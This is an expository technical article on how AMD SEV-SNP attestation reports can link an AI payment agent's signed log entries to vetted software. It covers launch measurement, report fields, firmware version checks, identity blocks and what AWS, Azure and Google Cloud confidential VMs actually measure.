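# Attestation of AI workloads in confidential virtual machines: what a hardware report proves about a record

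## Confidential virtual machines and the problem of self-reported records

A confidential virtual machine runs with its memory and registers encrypted by the processor, so that the people who run the host computer cannot read what happens inside or alter it without detection. The processor can also measure the software that the machine starts with and sign the result in an attestation report. AMD and other chip makers built the technology mainly for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud provider. It may also be useful for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions through other software. An agent's operator keeps records of what the agent did, and an attestation report might show which software produced those records.

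A company might let an AI agent approve payments to suppliers. An outside examiner reads the agent's code, which includes a rule that any payment above a set limit needs a manager's consent, and approves that version. Months later, an auditor questions one payment. The company says the vetted version approved it and provides a log entry that lists the invoice, the manager's consent, the decision and the time, and carries a valid digital signature. The auditor must decide how much of this to believe.

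### What the signature on the log proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. If one digit of the payment in the log entry changes, the digest almost certainly changes too. NIST, the US standards institute, calls its approved hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest, or find a file that matches a given digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the whole log entry.

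To sign the entry, the company's software computes the digest and combines it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the private key can make one. If a clerk later changes the amount, the check fails. Agent logs often also chain their entries by including in each one the digest of the one before, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain after it. Someone who holds the private key can still rebuild and re-sign the chain from any point without detection, unless an outsider has kept a copy of a later digest.

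Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signature's security depends on keeping the private key secret, and a product that conforms to the standard may still be part of an insecure system. In the payment case, the company holds the key, and the auditor wants to test the company's account. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes this as the standard limitation of any self-report: "the witness is also the suspect". The signature proves which key signed the entry but nothing about the program that used the key. If the company had swapped the vetted agent for a cheaper model, or switched off the rule about managers, the log could look the same and the signature would still verify. It would also verify if an employee with access to the key had typed the entry by hand, without the agent.

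Sokolov compares such a log to the logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. Even if the crew are honest and careful, investigators trust the flight recorder more, because its manufacturer sealed it and someone independent of the airline opens it. A companion paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), lists what an operator who controls the agent's software could do: invent, alter or withhold a record, or pass off old evidence of a healthy system as current. The paper assumes that this operator cannot extract the signing key from the hardware, and everything that follows depends heavily on that assumption.

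### Giving the key to someone else

One family of proposals changes who signs the record instead of relying on hardware. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, surveyed existing schemes for signed agent receipts and found that most keep the signing key with the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. Figuera's own protocol gives the key to the service that receives the agent's call. In the payment case, the bank would sign a receipt for the instruction, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in an append-only public log. The company could not forge such a receipt. But an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, a bank could collude with the operator, and Figuera concedes that services today have no reason to take part.

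*Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts the key in a separate program, and every call that needs a credential must pass through it. The program writes a log entry each time it signs or refuses a call. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, reach the log only through the agent's own runtime, and the design labels those entries as coming from the runtime. An administrator of the host can stop the program, but doing so leaves a visible gap in the log.

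The bank's receipt is better evidence that the bank received the instruction than anything a processor could sign. But the auditor needs to know which program sent the instruction and whether that program still contained the rule about managers. The bank saw only that an instruction arrived with valid credentials. Evidence about the program has to come from a layer below the software that the company controls.

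### What SEV-SNP promises

NIST's *Security Recommendations for Deploying Hypervisors* defines a hypervisor as the software that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, each with its own software stack. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write all the memory of its virtual machines. Whoever controls it could therefore copy the log's signing key out of the agent's memory or change the agent's code while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate running code from the rest of the computer, including the hypervisor. AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), which its EPYC server processors have supported since 2021.

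SEV-SNP differs from its predecessors partly in its threat model. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced it, explains that the 2016 and 2017 versions assumed the hypervisor was not malicious but might have exploitable bugs. SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor, the host's firmware, the attached devices and the other virtual machines are all malicious and may be working together. It is meant to provide confidentiality, integrity and attestation despite them.

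To keep each guest's data confidential, the memory controller encrypts the guest's private memory under a key that the hypervisor never gets, and the processor encrypts the guest's registers whenever control passes back to the hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, give the key length as 128 bits on the first generation of these chips and 256 bits on later generations.

Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from restoring an old copy of a memory page or swapping one page for another, since it can do both without reading the contents. AMD's integrity promise covers both cases, because a guest that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The promise does not cover shared pages, which carry network and disk traffic, so the guest's own software has to protect them.

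Attestation lets someone far away learn what a guest started with. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, hashes the launch image (the firmware and other bytes that the host loads before the guest starts) and later signs a report that contains this launch measurement. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, lays out the intended use in five steps:

1. The hypervisor launches the guest.
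2. The Secure Processor collects the measurements.
3. The guest's owner receives them in a report.
4. The owner compares them with the expected values and decides whether to trust the guest.
5. If satisfied, the owner hands over the secrets that the guest needs.

A hostile hypervisor can still launch the wrong image, but the owner can find out before trusting it with anything.

AMD designed the system to protect a guest's owner from the cloud provider and to treat the guest itself as fully trusted. In the payment case, however, the auditor suspects the company that owns the guest. The company chose the image and may have kept a login to the running machine, which would put it inside the protected boundary. Encrypted memory does little for the auditor here beyond keeping the host's staff away from the signing key. The measurement helps only if someone other than the company has established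 what the measured image contains and that it gives the company no access to the running machine.

### What it leaves out, and whom one must still trust

Confidential virtual machines are not designed to guarantee availability. The host can refuse to run a guest or stop it at any moment; in Powell's words, the cloud provider only "pushes the run button for the guest repeatedly". A log may therefore be missing entries, and a valid report on the machine will not reveal the gap.

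The hardware doesn't protect against bugs in the guest either. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the agent's program can send a malicious invoice by the normal route, and the hardware will keep shielding the compromised program from the host. Protection against side channels is partial. A guest shares caches and other parts of the processor with the host, so a hypervisor may infer secrets from timing and access patterns. AMD blocks some of these channels, and Asad and colleagues report that current chips can hide even the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which closes a channel that researchers had exploited. AMD leaves much of the remaining defense to the guest's programmers. If a side channel leaks the key that signs the log, the attacker can forge entries.

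The design also does not cover invasive physical attacks, such as putting a device between the processor and its memory chips or disturbing the voltage. In its security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD said it planned no mitigation for an attack that needs access to the motherboard, because its published threat model excludes such attacks.

The auditor still has to trust AMD to have built the chips without a backdoor, kept its root keys safe, written sound firmware for the Secure Processor and issued genuine certificates. The auditor must also trust whoever physically holds the server not to tamper with the hardware. In a cloud, as Asad and colleagues point out, this is usually the same firm that runs the hypervisor, so the auditor trusts the firm with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. That is tolerable when the firm is a large provider with no stake in the payment.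 If the company under audit owns the server, the auditor is relying on that company not to tamper with it, and a report from that server deserves less weight even when every signature is valid.

We must also trust the workload's code, which in the payment case means trusting the examiner who read it. Sokolov concludes that hardware changes whom we have to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust. That seems right, though the change has some value because AMD has less reason than the company to lie about one supplier's invoice.

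### Who checks what

Engineers describe these exchanges using terms from the RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) architecture, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out in *RFC 9334* for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023. The architecture has five main roles.

| Role | Task | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The confidential virtual machine that runs the agent, together with the AMD Secure Processor |
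| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and gives a verdict | A checking service that the auditor chooses |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The auditor, or a bank that wants proof before it pays |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | AMD, through its certificates |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurement that the verifier should expect | The examiner who vetted the agent |

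One party may hold several roles, and some combinations undermine the evidence. If the company supplies the reference value, a match shows the auditor that the company ran the image it chose, but not whether anyone vetted that image.

The architecture also separates the part of an attester that takes measurements from the part being measured, so that software cannot forge evidence about itself. In SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor measures the guest and signs the report. This only partly answers Sokolov's complaint about self-reports, because a guest can add 64 bytes of its own choosing to each report, and Powell notes that AMD's firmware does not interpret them. Whatever the agent's software writes about the payment is therefore still a self-report, but the auditor can find out which software made it.

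A report can also be genuine but old. To guard against this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the attester includes it in the signed data, which shows that the signing happened after the nonce was sent. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values in the evidence may be much older than the signature, and that the attester's state may change immediately afterwards. With SEV-SNP, the measurement always dates from launch, however recent the report. An auditor who arrives months after the payment can use a new nonce only to get a report from a machine that is running at that time. Someone must therefore have collected the report while the machine that handled the payment was still running, and kept it with the log.

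### Five links from the log entry to the vetted agent

The auditor can conclude that the vetted agent approved the payment, and did so as its examiner expected, only if all five links in a chain hold. If any link fails, the remaining links cannot establish that conclusion.

1. Record to report: the data that the hardware signs must contain a digest of the log entry, or of the public key that checks its signature. Without this link the company could staple a genuine report from one machine to an entry that it wrote on another.
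2. Report to genuine hardware: the report's signature must lead back to AMD through valid certificates. If someone has extracted a chip's signing key, that person can write a report for any image without running a confidential virtual machine at all.
3. Report to launch image: the launch measurement must cover the software that handled the payment. If the agent fetches its code or its model from a disk or the network after launch, and nothing in the measured image checks what arrives, the company can change the agent while the measurement stays the same.
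4. Launch image to vetted source: somebody must be able to show that the measured bytes came from the source code that the examiner read. Where this fails, the report correctly identifies a program that nobody has examined, or one into which someone slipped a backdoor during the build.
5. Image to later behaviour: the program must go on doing what its examiner expected once it is running. A vetted and correctly measured agent can still approve a fraudulent payment, because an attacker exploited a bug after launch, because the invoice was false, or because the model made a mistake.

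## How AMD SEV-SNP measures a launch and signs a report

An attestation report identifies the software in a guest by a 48-byte number, the launch measurement. To use this number, the auditor has to know which changes to the payment agent would alter it. Under AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the hypervisor builds the guest by sending commands to the AMD Secure Processor, whose firmware hashes each piece of memory as it is added.

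### From an empty guest to a running one

The hypervisor begins the launch with the command SNP_LAUNCH_START, which passes the guest's policy to the firmware. The policy sets, for example, whether the host may debug the guest. The firmware checks the policy against the machine's settings and stops the launch if they conflict. Otherwise, it sets the digest to zero and generates random keys that the guest later uses to exchange private messages with the Secure Processor.

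The hypervisor then calls SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE for each page of initial memory, normally 4 KB at a time. For each page, the firmware fills in a 112-byte structure and hashes it with SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 48-byte output:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ structure length ‖ page type ‖ migration flag ‖ privilege permissions ‖ guest address)

The sign ‖ means concatenation. The guest address is where the guest will find the page. The permissions specify which privilege levels inside the guest may read, write or execute the page, and the migration flag marks pages that help move a guest to another machine. The hypervisor may also hand over 2 MB at once, but the firmware hashes that as 512 pages of 4 KB, so the result is the same.

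SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH ends the process. The firmware stores the last digest as the launch measurement, marks the guest as running, and rejects any later SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE for that guest. The hypervisor can let the guest execute its first instruction only after this command completes.

### A launch of three pages

Suppose the whole payment agent fits into three pages. Page A holds the program, including its rule about managers, and page B holds the payment limit. Page V holds the virtual processor's initial register values, including the address of its first instruction. AMD calls this kind of page a virtual machine save area (VMSA). In the table, H stands for SHA-384 and the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number. The table omits the length, flag and permissions, which stay the same throughout.

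| Step | Page | Guest address | Digest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | D0 = 0 |
| 1 | A (normal) | 0x1000 | D1 = H(D0, H(A), normal, 0x1000) |
| 2 | B (normal) | 0x2000 | D2 = H(D1, H(B), normal, 0x2000) |
| 3 | V (VMSA) | 0x3000 | D3 = H(D2, H(V), VMSA, 0x3000) |

D3 is the launch measurement. If the company raises the limit in page B by changing one byte, H(B) changes. D1 stays the same, but D2 changes because it depends on H(B), and D3 changes because it depends on D2.

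If the host loads the original page B at 0x5000 instead, H(B) stays the same but the address in step 2 differs, so D2 and D3 change again. The measurement has to include the address because programs jump to particular addresses, and a host that could rearrange pages undetected might make the agent skip the check on managers.

Loading B before A also changes D3, even though the guest's memory ends up the same. A different measurement therefore doesn't always mean different software. Whoever computes the reference value has to reproduce the order in which the particular hypervisor loads pages. The number of virtual processors also affects the measurement, because each one has its own page of initial register values.

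To get an altered agent past the auditor, the company would need a different set of pages that leads to the same D3, and finding one would mean breaking SHA-384.

Real launch images are much larger. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in a typical launch covers the boot firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that the kernel unpacks at startup), the kernel's command line and the starting registers. The free tool sev-snp-measure computes the expected value from these parts and the number of virtual processors. The computed value matches the measurement only if everyone who builds the parts gets the same bytes. The measurement doesn't cover anything the guest loads later from a disk or the network.

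### Pages that count without their contents

The hypervisor labels each page with one of six types, and the firmware hashes the contents of only two of them.

| Page type | Who supplies the contents | Does the firmware hash them? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hypervisor | Yes |
| VMSA | Hypervisor | Yes, but it treats two clock fields as zero |
| Zero | Secure Processor, which writes zeros | No |
| Secrets | Secure Processor, which writes fresh keys | No |
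| CPUID | Hypervisor, subject to a check | No |
| Unmeasured | Hypervisor | No |

When the firmware doesn't hash a page's contents, it puts zero in their place in the formula. The formula still includes the page's type, address and permissions, so a host cannot relabel a normal page as unmeasured without changing the result.

The measurement can safely leave out the contents of a zero page because the firmware writes the zeros itself. It also leaves out the contents of the secrets page, which holds the random message keys. If the firmware hashed those keys, the same image would have a different measurement at every launch, and nobody could publish a reference value for it.

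An unmeasured page is riskier because the firmware encrypts whatever bytes the hypervisor left there. Asad and colleagues explain that this page type is for memory the guest will initialize itself. It is safe as long as the measured code overwrites the page before using it, so an examiner vetting an image has to check that it does.

Software uses the CPUID instruction to find out which features a processor has. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies a table of results at launch. Asad and colleagues contradict themselves about this table, saying in one passage that the launch measurement includes it and in another that only its address is included. The specification supports the second description, because AMD sets the contents field of the formula to zero for a CPUID page. Two guests with the same measurement may therefore have received different lists of features.

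The firmware checks the list before accepting it. If a value would make the guest insecure, the firmware writes an acceptable value into the page, returns an error, and adds the page to neither the guest nor the digest in that attempt. It does not check values outside two standard ranges. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes the list as validated by the Secure Processor, which is a weaker property than being measured. The guest has some assurance that the values are safe, but the auditor cannot tell from the measurement which features the agent saw. This makes no difference for most programs, but it could matter for one that switches off a protection when the processor appears not to support it.

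### What else the report contains

The report is 1,184 bytes long. The signature covers the first 672 bytes, and the last 512 hold the signature itself. These are the fields that a verifier is most likely to need:

| Field | Where the value comes from | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| VERSION | Firmware | Gives the report's format |
| MEASUREMENT | Firmware, at launch | Identifies the launch image |
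| POLICY | Guest's owner, through the host | Shows what the host may do to the guest |
| REPORT_DATA | Software in the guest | Can tie the report to a key or a record |
| HOST_DATA | Hypervisor, at launch | Holds 32 bytes of the host's choosing |
| VMPL | Requester, within limits | Gives a privilege level inside the guest |
| CURRENT_TCB, COMMITTED_TCB, REPORTED_TCB, LAUNCH_TCB | Firmware; the host can lower REPORTED_TCB | Give the versions of AMD's firmware and microcode |
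| PLATFORM_INFO | Firmware | Shows the machine's security settings |
| LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR, CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR | Firmware | Show which security fixes are active |
| CHIP_ID | Firmware | Identifies the chip, unless the host hides it |
| Processor family, model and stepping | Firmware | Needed to read the version fields correctly |
| REPORT_ID | Firmware, at random | Identifies one running guest |
| REPORT_ID_MA | Firmware | Identifies the guest's migration agent, if it has one |
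| GUEST_SVN, FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID, ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | Guest's owner, through the identity block | Show who authorized the image, and which version it is |

The January 2025 specification describes version 3 of the report. Version 5 added the two mitigation vectors, so a verifier's program has to read the VERSION field before it interprets the rest of the report.

REPORT_ID stays the same for as long as a guest exists. If the company collected one report when the agent started and another when it approved the payment, matching values show that both came from the same guest, with no restart in between.

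A migration agent is a second confidential virtual machine that can move the guest to another computer. It receives the guest's state during the move, so AMD advises verifiers to check the agent's report as well.

### Settings that the measurement does not cover

The digest doesn't cover the policy, so the same image has the same measurement whether or not its policy allows debugging. If the policy's DEBUG bit is 1, the hypervisor can have the Secure Processor decrypt the guest's memory or encrypt data to write into it. The company's accomplice at the host could then copy the key that signs the log or change the payment limit after launch, and MEASUREMENT would still match the vetted agent. A verifier must therefore reject any report in which DEBUG is 1.

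The host cannot change the policy during the guest's lifetime. Other policy bits forbid a migration agent or require ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues also recommend requiring PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, a newer bit that stops the hypervisor from relocating the guest's pages. AMD added it after researchers used relocation to infer what was in memory.

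The measurement also excludes HOST_DATA, a 32-byte field that the hypervisor sets at launch and the firmware copies into every report without interpreting it. An operator could use the field to hold the digest of a configuration file. A matching digest would prove little about the agent's behavior unless the vetted code also checked its configuration against that digest.

PLATFORM_INFO describes the machine. One bit shows whether simultaneous multithreading is on. This feature lets two threads share a processor core, which gives an attacker in one thread more chances to spy on the other. Another bit shows whether ciphertext hiding is active. Bit 5 shows whether the firmware has checked, since the last reset, that no two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker who can make two addresses do so can bypass the guest's memory protection.

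AMD's security bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also lists bit 5 as the sign of a fix. Academic researchers had found that an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but issued the fix anyway. The auditor has good reason to require the bit if the company keeps the server in its own building.

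### Who asked for the report

Software in the guest requests a report by sending a message through the hypervisor to the Secure Processor. The software encrypts each message with a key from the secrets page and includes a sequence number, so the hypervisor can block the exchange but should not be able to read, alter or replay it.

In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, Horvat (2024) tested this claim with a symbolic model, which treats the cryptography as perfect and searches for flaws in the message exchange. Horvat found that the messages are not specific to any platform and showed several ways to exploit this, including one that compromises the integrity of the attestation report. A verifier cannot detect such a flaw by checking signatures, because the Secure Processor's signature would still be genuine.

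The host can also request a report on a guest directly. The firmware then sets VMPL to 0xffffffff and fills REPORT_DATA with zeros, so the host cannot use this request to attach its own log entry to the guest's measurement.

In a report that the guest requested, VMPL (virtual machine privilege level) is a number from 0 to 3, where 0 is the most privileged. Software can only obtain a report marked with its own level or a less privileged one.

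Some guests reserve level 0 for a small trusted program, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which AMD specifies in *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026). The module can provide services such as a virtual security chip to the operating system, which then runs at another level, such as 2. According to Asad and colleagues, the module erases the level 0 key from the secrets page once it has started, so the operating system cannot pose as the module when requesting a report. The launch measurement covers both programs, so a new version of either changes it. The module can also supply a list of its services along with a report. A verifier that relies on one of those services should require VMPL 0, because a report marked 2 may have come from the operating system.

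The level does not identify an individual program. Powell explains that software on Linux requests reports through the device file /dev/sev-guest. If the payment agent and a maintenance tool run in the same operating system and can both open that file, either can get a report with the same MEASUREMENT and VMPL and with any REPORT_DATA it chooses. Whoever vets the image has to examine how the operating system restricts access to the device, and every program in the image that can access it.

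### Firmware versions and security fixes

SEV-SNP's guarantees depend on AMD's firmware and microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. When Google researchers reported that an attacker might load malicious microcode and so remove a guest's protection, AMD released a microcode update and made the fix visible in the attestation report. Each TCB version field in the report lists the security versions of the Secure Processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode.

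A host can install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if something goes wrong. CURRENT_TCB gives the versions running now, and COMMITTED_TCB gives the oldest versions the machine can still return to. LAUNCH_TCB gives the versions in use when the guest started. REPORTED_TCB determines which key signs the report, and the hypervisor can temporarily keep it at an older value to give guest owners time to fetch the new key's certificate.

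Advice differs on which of these to check. Powell's slides recommend checking COMMITTED_TCB to see whether the firmware fixes the known vulnerabilities, and treat CURRENT_TCB as informational. Asad and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for REPORTED_TCB. Since REPORTED_TCB should never exceed COMMITTED_TCB, checking REPORTED_TCB is stricter and will sometimes reject a machine that already has the fix.

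A minimum for REPORTED_TCB is also harder to cheat than one for COMMITTED_TCB. An attacker who has stolen the signing key for version 20 of the SEV-SNP firmware can forge a report and write 29 into COMMITTED_TCB. But AMD's certificate for that key lists version 20, so a verifier that compares the certificate with REPORTED_TCB will detect any other version in that field. The minimum for REPORTED_TCB is therefore the safer check, and a check on COMMITTED_TCB can be added to it.

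The verifier has to compare each version component separately. The field packs all the components into 64 bits, with the microcode version in the highest bits. Suppose the verifier requires microcode 10 and SEV-SNP firmware 29, and a machine has microcode 11 and firmware 20. Read as one integer, the machine's value is higher than the minimum, although its firmware is nine versions too old. Glaze (2024), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, a draft standard for recording reference values, warns that such a comparison allows downgrade attacks. The verifier must also know the processor generation, because the newer EPYC 9005 chips arrange the field differently and add a fifth component.

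AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) shows what these checks look like in practice. Researchers at ETH Zurich had found that an administrator of the host could alter the routing of certain memory accesses, which might compromise a guest's integrity. AMD lists these minimum versions of the SEV-SNP firmware for the fix:

| Processor series | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version | Mitigation bit |
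|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29 | 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | none listed |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | none listed |

Version 5 of the report contains two mitigation vectors, in which each bit stands for one security fix. LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR shows which fixes were active when the guest started, and CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR shows which are active when the Secure Processor makes the report.

A version number alone may be misleading after a live update, in which the host replaces the firmware while guests are running. Some fixes also depend on the state of the machine, such as the table that records which guest owns each page of memory. Sampat (2026), in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, added Linux support for a command that checks whether a fix is in place without completely rebuilding that table. A set bit is then better evidence of the fix than the version number.

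If a fix appears in CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR but not in LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR, the guest began running before the fix was active, and an attacker may have exploited the flaw in the meantime. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2026), the meaning of each bit varies with the processor and the bug, so verifiers have to look it up in AMD's security bulletins.

### The keys behind the signature

AMD holds a root key, the ARK, which is the final point of trust for all its reports. AMD uses the ARK to sign an intermediate key, the ASK, for each processor family. The ASK certifies the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), which usually signs the reports.

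The Secure Processor derives the VCEK from a secret that AMD fused into the chip and from the value of REPORTED_TCB, so the key differs between chips and changes when REPORTED_TCB changes. Firmware can compute the keys for its own version and for older ones. By design, someone who steals the key for one version cannot compute the key for another, although researchers have extracted the underlying secret from one generation of chips.

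A VCEK certificate identifies the individual chip. Cloud providers that would rather not reveal this can use a VLEK (Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key), whose certificate does not contain a chip identifier. AMD keeps a separate secret for each provider that enrolls. When the provider asks for a key for one of its machines, AMD encrypts the key material so that only that machine's chip can unwrap it, and the provider loads it into the firmware. AMD certifies VLEKs with the ASVK, an intermediate key separate from the ASK, and this certificate chain also leads back to the ARK.

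Asad and colleagues consider the VCEK and the VLEK equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware, but the two differ in practice for an auditor. A VLEK shows that the machine belongs to a provider enrolled with AMD, which helps if the auditor worries that the company ran the agent on its own server. But the auditor cannot use a VLEK to tell the provider's machines apart, and someone who stole one could sign reports for any of them.

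The host can also stop the Secure Processor from signing reports. The firmware then still returns a report, but fills its signature field with zeros. A verifier's program has to treat this as a failure rather than defer the signature check.

### Checking a report

Asad and colleagues divide the verifier's work into six steps:

1. Receive the report from the guest, usually over an encrypted connection.
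2. Read CHIP_ID, REPORTED_TCB and the processor model, which determine the certificates to look for.
3. Fetch the certificates and the list of revoked ones from AMD's Key Distribution Service.
4. Check each certificate's signature and dates, and make sure that AMD has not revoked it. The versions and chip identifier in a VCEK certificate must agree with the report.
5. Hash the first 672 bytes of the report and check the signature against the public key in the certificate.
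6. Compare the contents with what the verifier requires: MEASUREMENT, POLICY, VMPL, REPORT_DATA, the firmware versions, PLATFORM_INFO and the mitigation vectors.

In step 4, the verifier must compare AMD's root certificate with a copy it already holds. If it accepts whatever root it downloads, an attacker on the network can substitute an entire false chain. The other certificates can come from any source, even the hypervisor, which can supply them along with the report. If a hostile host supplies a forged certificate, the verifier will detect it because the signatures will not lead back to the real root.

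After step 5, the verifier knows that AMD hardware signed the report, assuming nobody has stolen a key. But the Secure Processor signs reports for any image anyone launches. The company could rent a suitable server, start an agent without the rule about managers and obtain a report with a valid signature. Only the comparison of MEASUREMENT in step 6 would reveal that the image was different.

The company could also attach the vetted agent's report to a log entry from another machine. The measurement would still match and only REPORT_DATA would not, so a verifier that skipped that field would accept the wrong record.

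### The identity block

In the process described so far, the guest starts running before anyone checks its measurement. An owner who wants an earlier check can prepare an identity block, a 96-byte structure that contains the expected measurement, the expected policy, two labels for the image and a version number called GUEST_SVN. The owner signs the block with an ID key and gives the host the block, the signature and the public key.

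The hypervisor passes all three to the Secure Processor with SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The firmware compares the expected measurement with the one it computed, then compares the policies, then checks the signature. If any check fails, the firmware does not let the guest run. If all of them pass, it puts the digest of the ID key into every report on that guest.

This catches a host that loads the wrong image by mistake, or one that tampers with the image but still supplies the owner's block. A hostile host can avoid the check, because AMD's specification makes the block optional and the firmware has no list of legitimate owners. The host could leave the block out, or write a new one for a different image and sign it with its own key. The guest would then start normally, and the deception would be discovered only when a verifier found the report's ID_KEY_DIGEST missing or wrong.

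The block does protect secrets from such a guest. When a guest requests an encryption key, the firmware always includes the digest of the ID key, or of the key that certified it, in the derivation. The payment agent could use a derived key to encrypt its log-signing key on disk. An image that the host launched under another ID key would get a different derived key and could not decrypt the file.

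A verifier can also use the ID key to accept any measurement that an authorized signer has approved, instead of only one measurement. In the payment case, the examiner would hold the ID key and sign a new block for each version of the agent that passed the examination. The auditor would need only the digest of the examiner's key, so the company could install an approved update without sending the auditor a new reference value. If the examiner works for a larger firm, the firm can keep an author key and use it to certify the ID keys of its staff. The report includes the author key's digest, so the auditor can accept anyone the firm has certified.

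An old version with a known bug keeps its valid block, so the auditor should also set a minimum for GUEST_SVN, and the examiner must raise GUEST_SVN whenever a fix matters. If the examiner approves a bad version or loses the key, ID_KEY_DIGEST will not change. The company must not hold the ID key, for the same reason that it must not supply the reference value. The report includes MEASUREMENT whoever signed the block, so an auditor with doubts can still ask the examiner which source code corresponds to that exact value.

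## What cloud providers' confidential VMs measure

In the three-page example, the payment agent was part of the launch image, so any change to the agent changed the launch measurement. Machines rented from the large cloud providers usually start differently. The provider loads its own virtual firmware, the equivalent of a physical computer's BIOS, and the processor measures it. The firmware then starts an operating system from the customer's disk. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined confidential VMs on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and found that the SEV-SNP measurement on all three covered the firmware but not the operating system or anything else on the disk.

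### Two disks with the same measurement

Suppose the company rents two machines of the same type from AWS and installs the vetted agent on one machine's disk and a copy without the rule about managers on the other's. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* explains that the firmware runs before any code in the customer's image. The Secure Processor has therefore finished measuring before anything reads the disk.

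| | Machine with the vetted agent | Machine with the altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | AWS's current version | AWS's current version |
| Virtual processors | 4 | 4 |
| Disk | Requires a manager's consent | Doesn't require it |
| MEASUREMENT | M | M |
| REPORT_DATA | Digest of this agent's key | Digest of this agent's key |

M has the same value in both columns, and AMD's signature is genuine on both reports, so a verifier that pins M will accept either machine.

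Secure boot makes the firmware refuse any boot loader without an approved signature, and AWS lets customers choose which signatures to approve. When Eisoldt and colleagues configured secure boot, the measurement stayed the same, because the firmware loads these settings only after the measurement is complete. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the report whether secure boot was on.

### How the three providers differ

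| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured firmware | AWS's build of OVMF, an open-source firmware | Microsoft's paravisor and boot firmware | Google's own version of OVMF |
| Source of the reference value | Anyone can compute it from published code | Microsoft | Google, in a signed file |
| Can the guest fill REPORT_DATA? | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Key that signs the report | VCEK on Dedicated Hosts, VLEK on shared hardware | VCEK | VCEK |
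| Where the provider's vTPM runs | Outside the guest | Inside the guest | Outside the guest |

AWS's firmware is the easiest to check because AWS publishes the source with a build process that should produce identical bytes on any computer. The auditor can rebuild the firmware and compute the reference value with sev-snp-measure. AWS does not measure the customer's disk, and outsiders would struggle to predict the value if it did. Eisoldt and colleagues found that AWS passes each customer image through a closed-source tool that modifies it, and that customers cannot download the result.

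Google signs a launch endorsement for each firmware release. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, the endorsement lists the expected MEASUREMENT for each number of virtual processors, and customers can also download the firmware binary and check its hash. The auditor can therefore confirm that the machine started with Google's unmodified firmware, but cannot rebuild the firmware to find out what it does, because the source is closed. Google also starts every new machine with its latest firmware, so the measurement may change after a relaunch even if the company has changed nothing. A verifier would do better to accept any value that Google has endorsed above a minimum security version than to insist on one hash.

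Azure puts another layer of software, the paravisor, between the operating system and the hardware. Oo's *OpenHCL* describes it as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level, so that systems such as Windows can run without full support for confidential computing. Microsoft has released an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* described it as already in use on Azure, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that the confidential VMs they studied still ran a closed version. According to the documentation of Constellation, a system for running clusters of confidential VMs, reproducible builds were not yet available. Until Microsoft provides them, the auditor cannot connect the published source code to the measured hash.

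Azure is also the only one of the three to use the identity block, according to *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, a comparison of the three clouds' reports by the vendor enclaive. Microsoft supplies the block. Eisoldt and colleagues found no way for customers to supply their own on any of the three clouds, so an examiner cannot approve agents there by signing identity blocks.

On AWS and Google Cloud, software in the guest can request a report with any REPORT_DATA value. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* shows how to do this with the open-source tool snpguest. On Azure, the paravisor fills the field with the hash of a short text that Microsoft calls the runtime claims. This text contains the vTPM's public keys, some of the machine's settings and 64 bytes of the user's choice.

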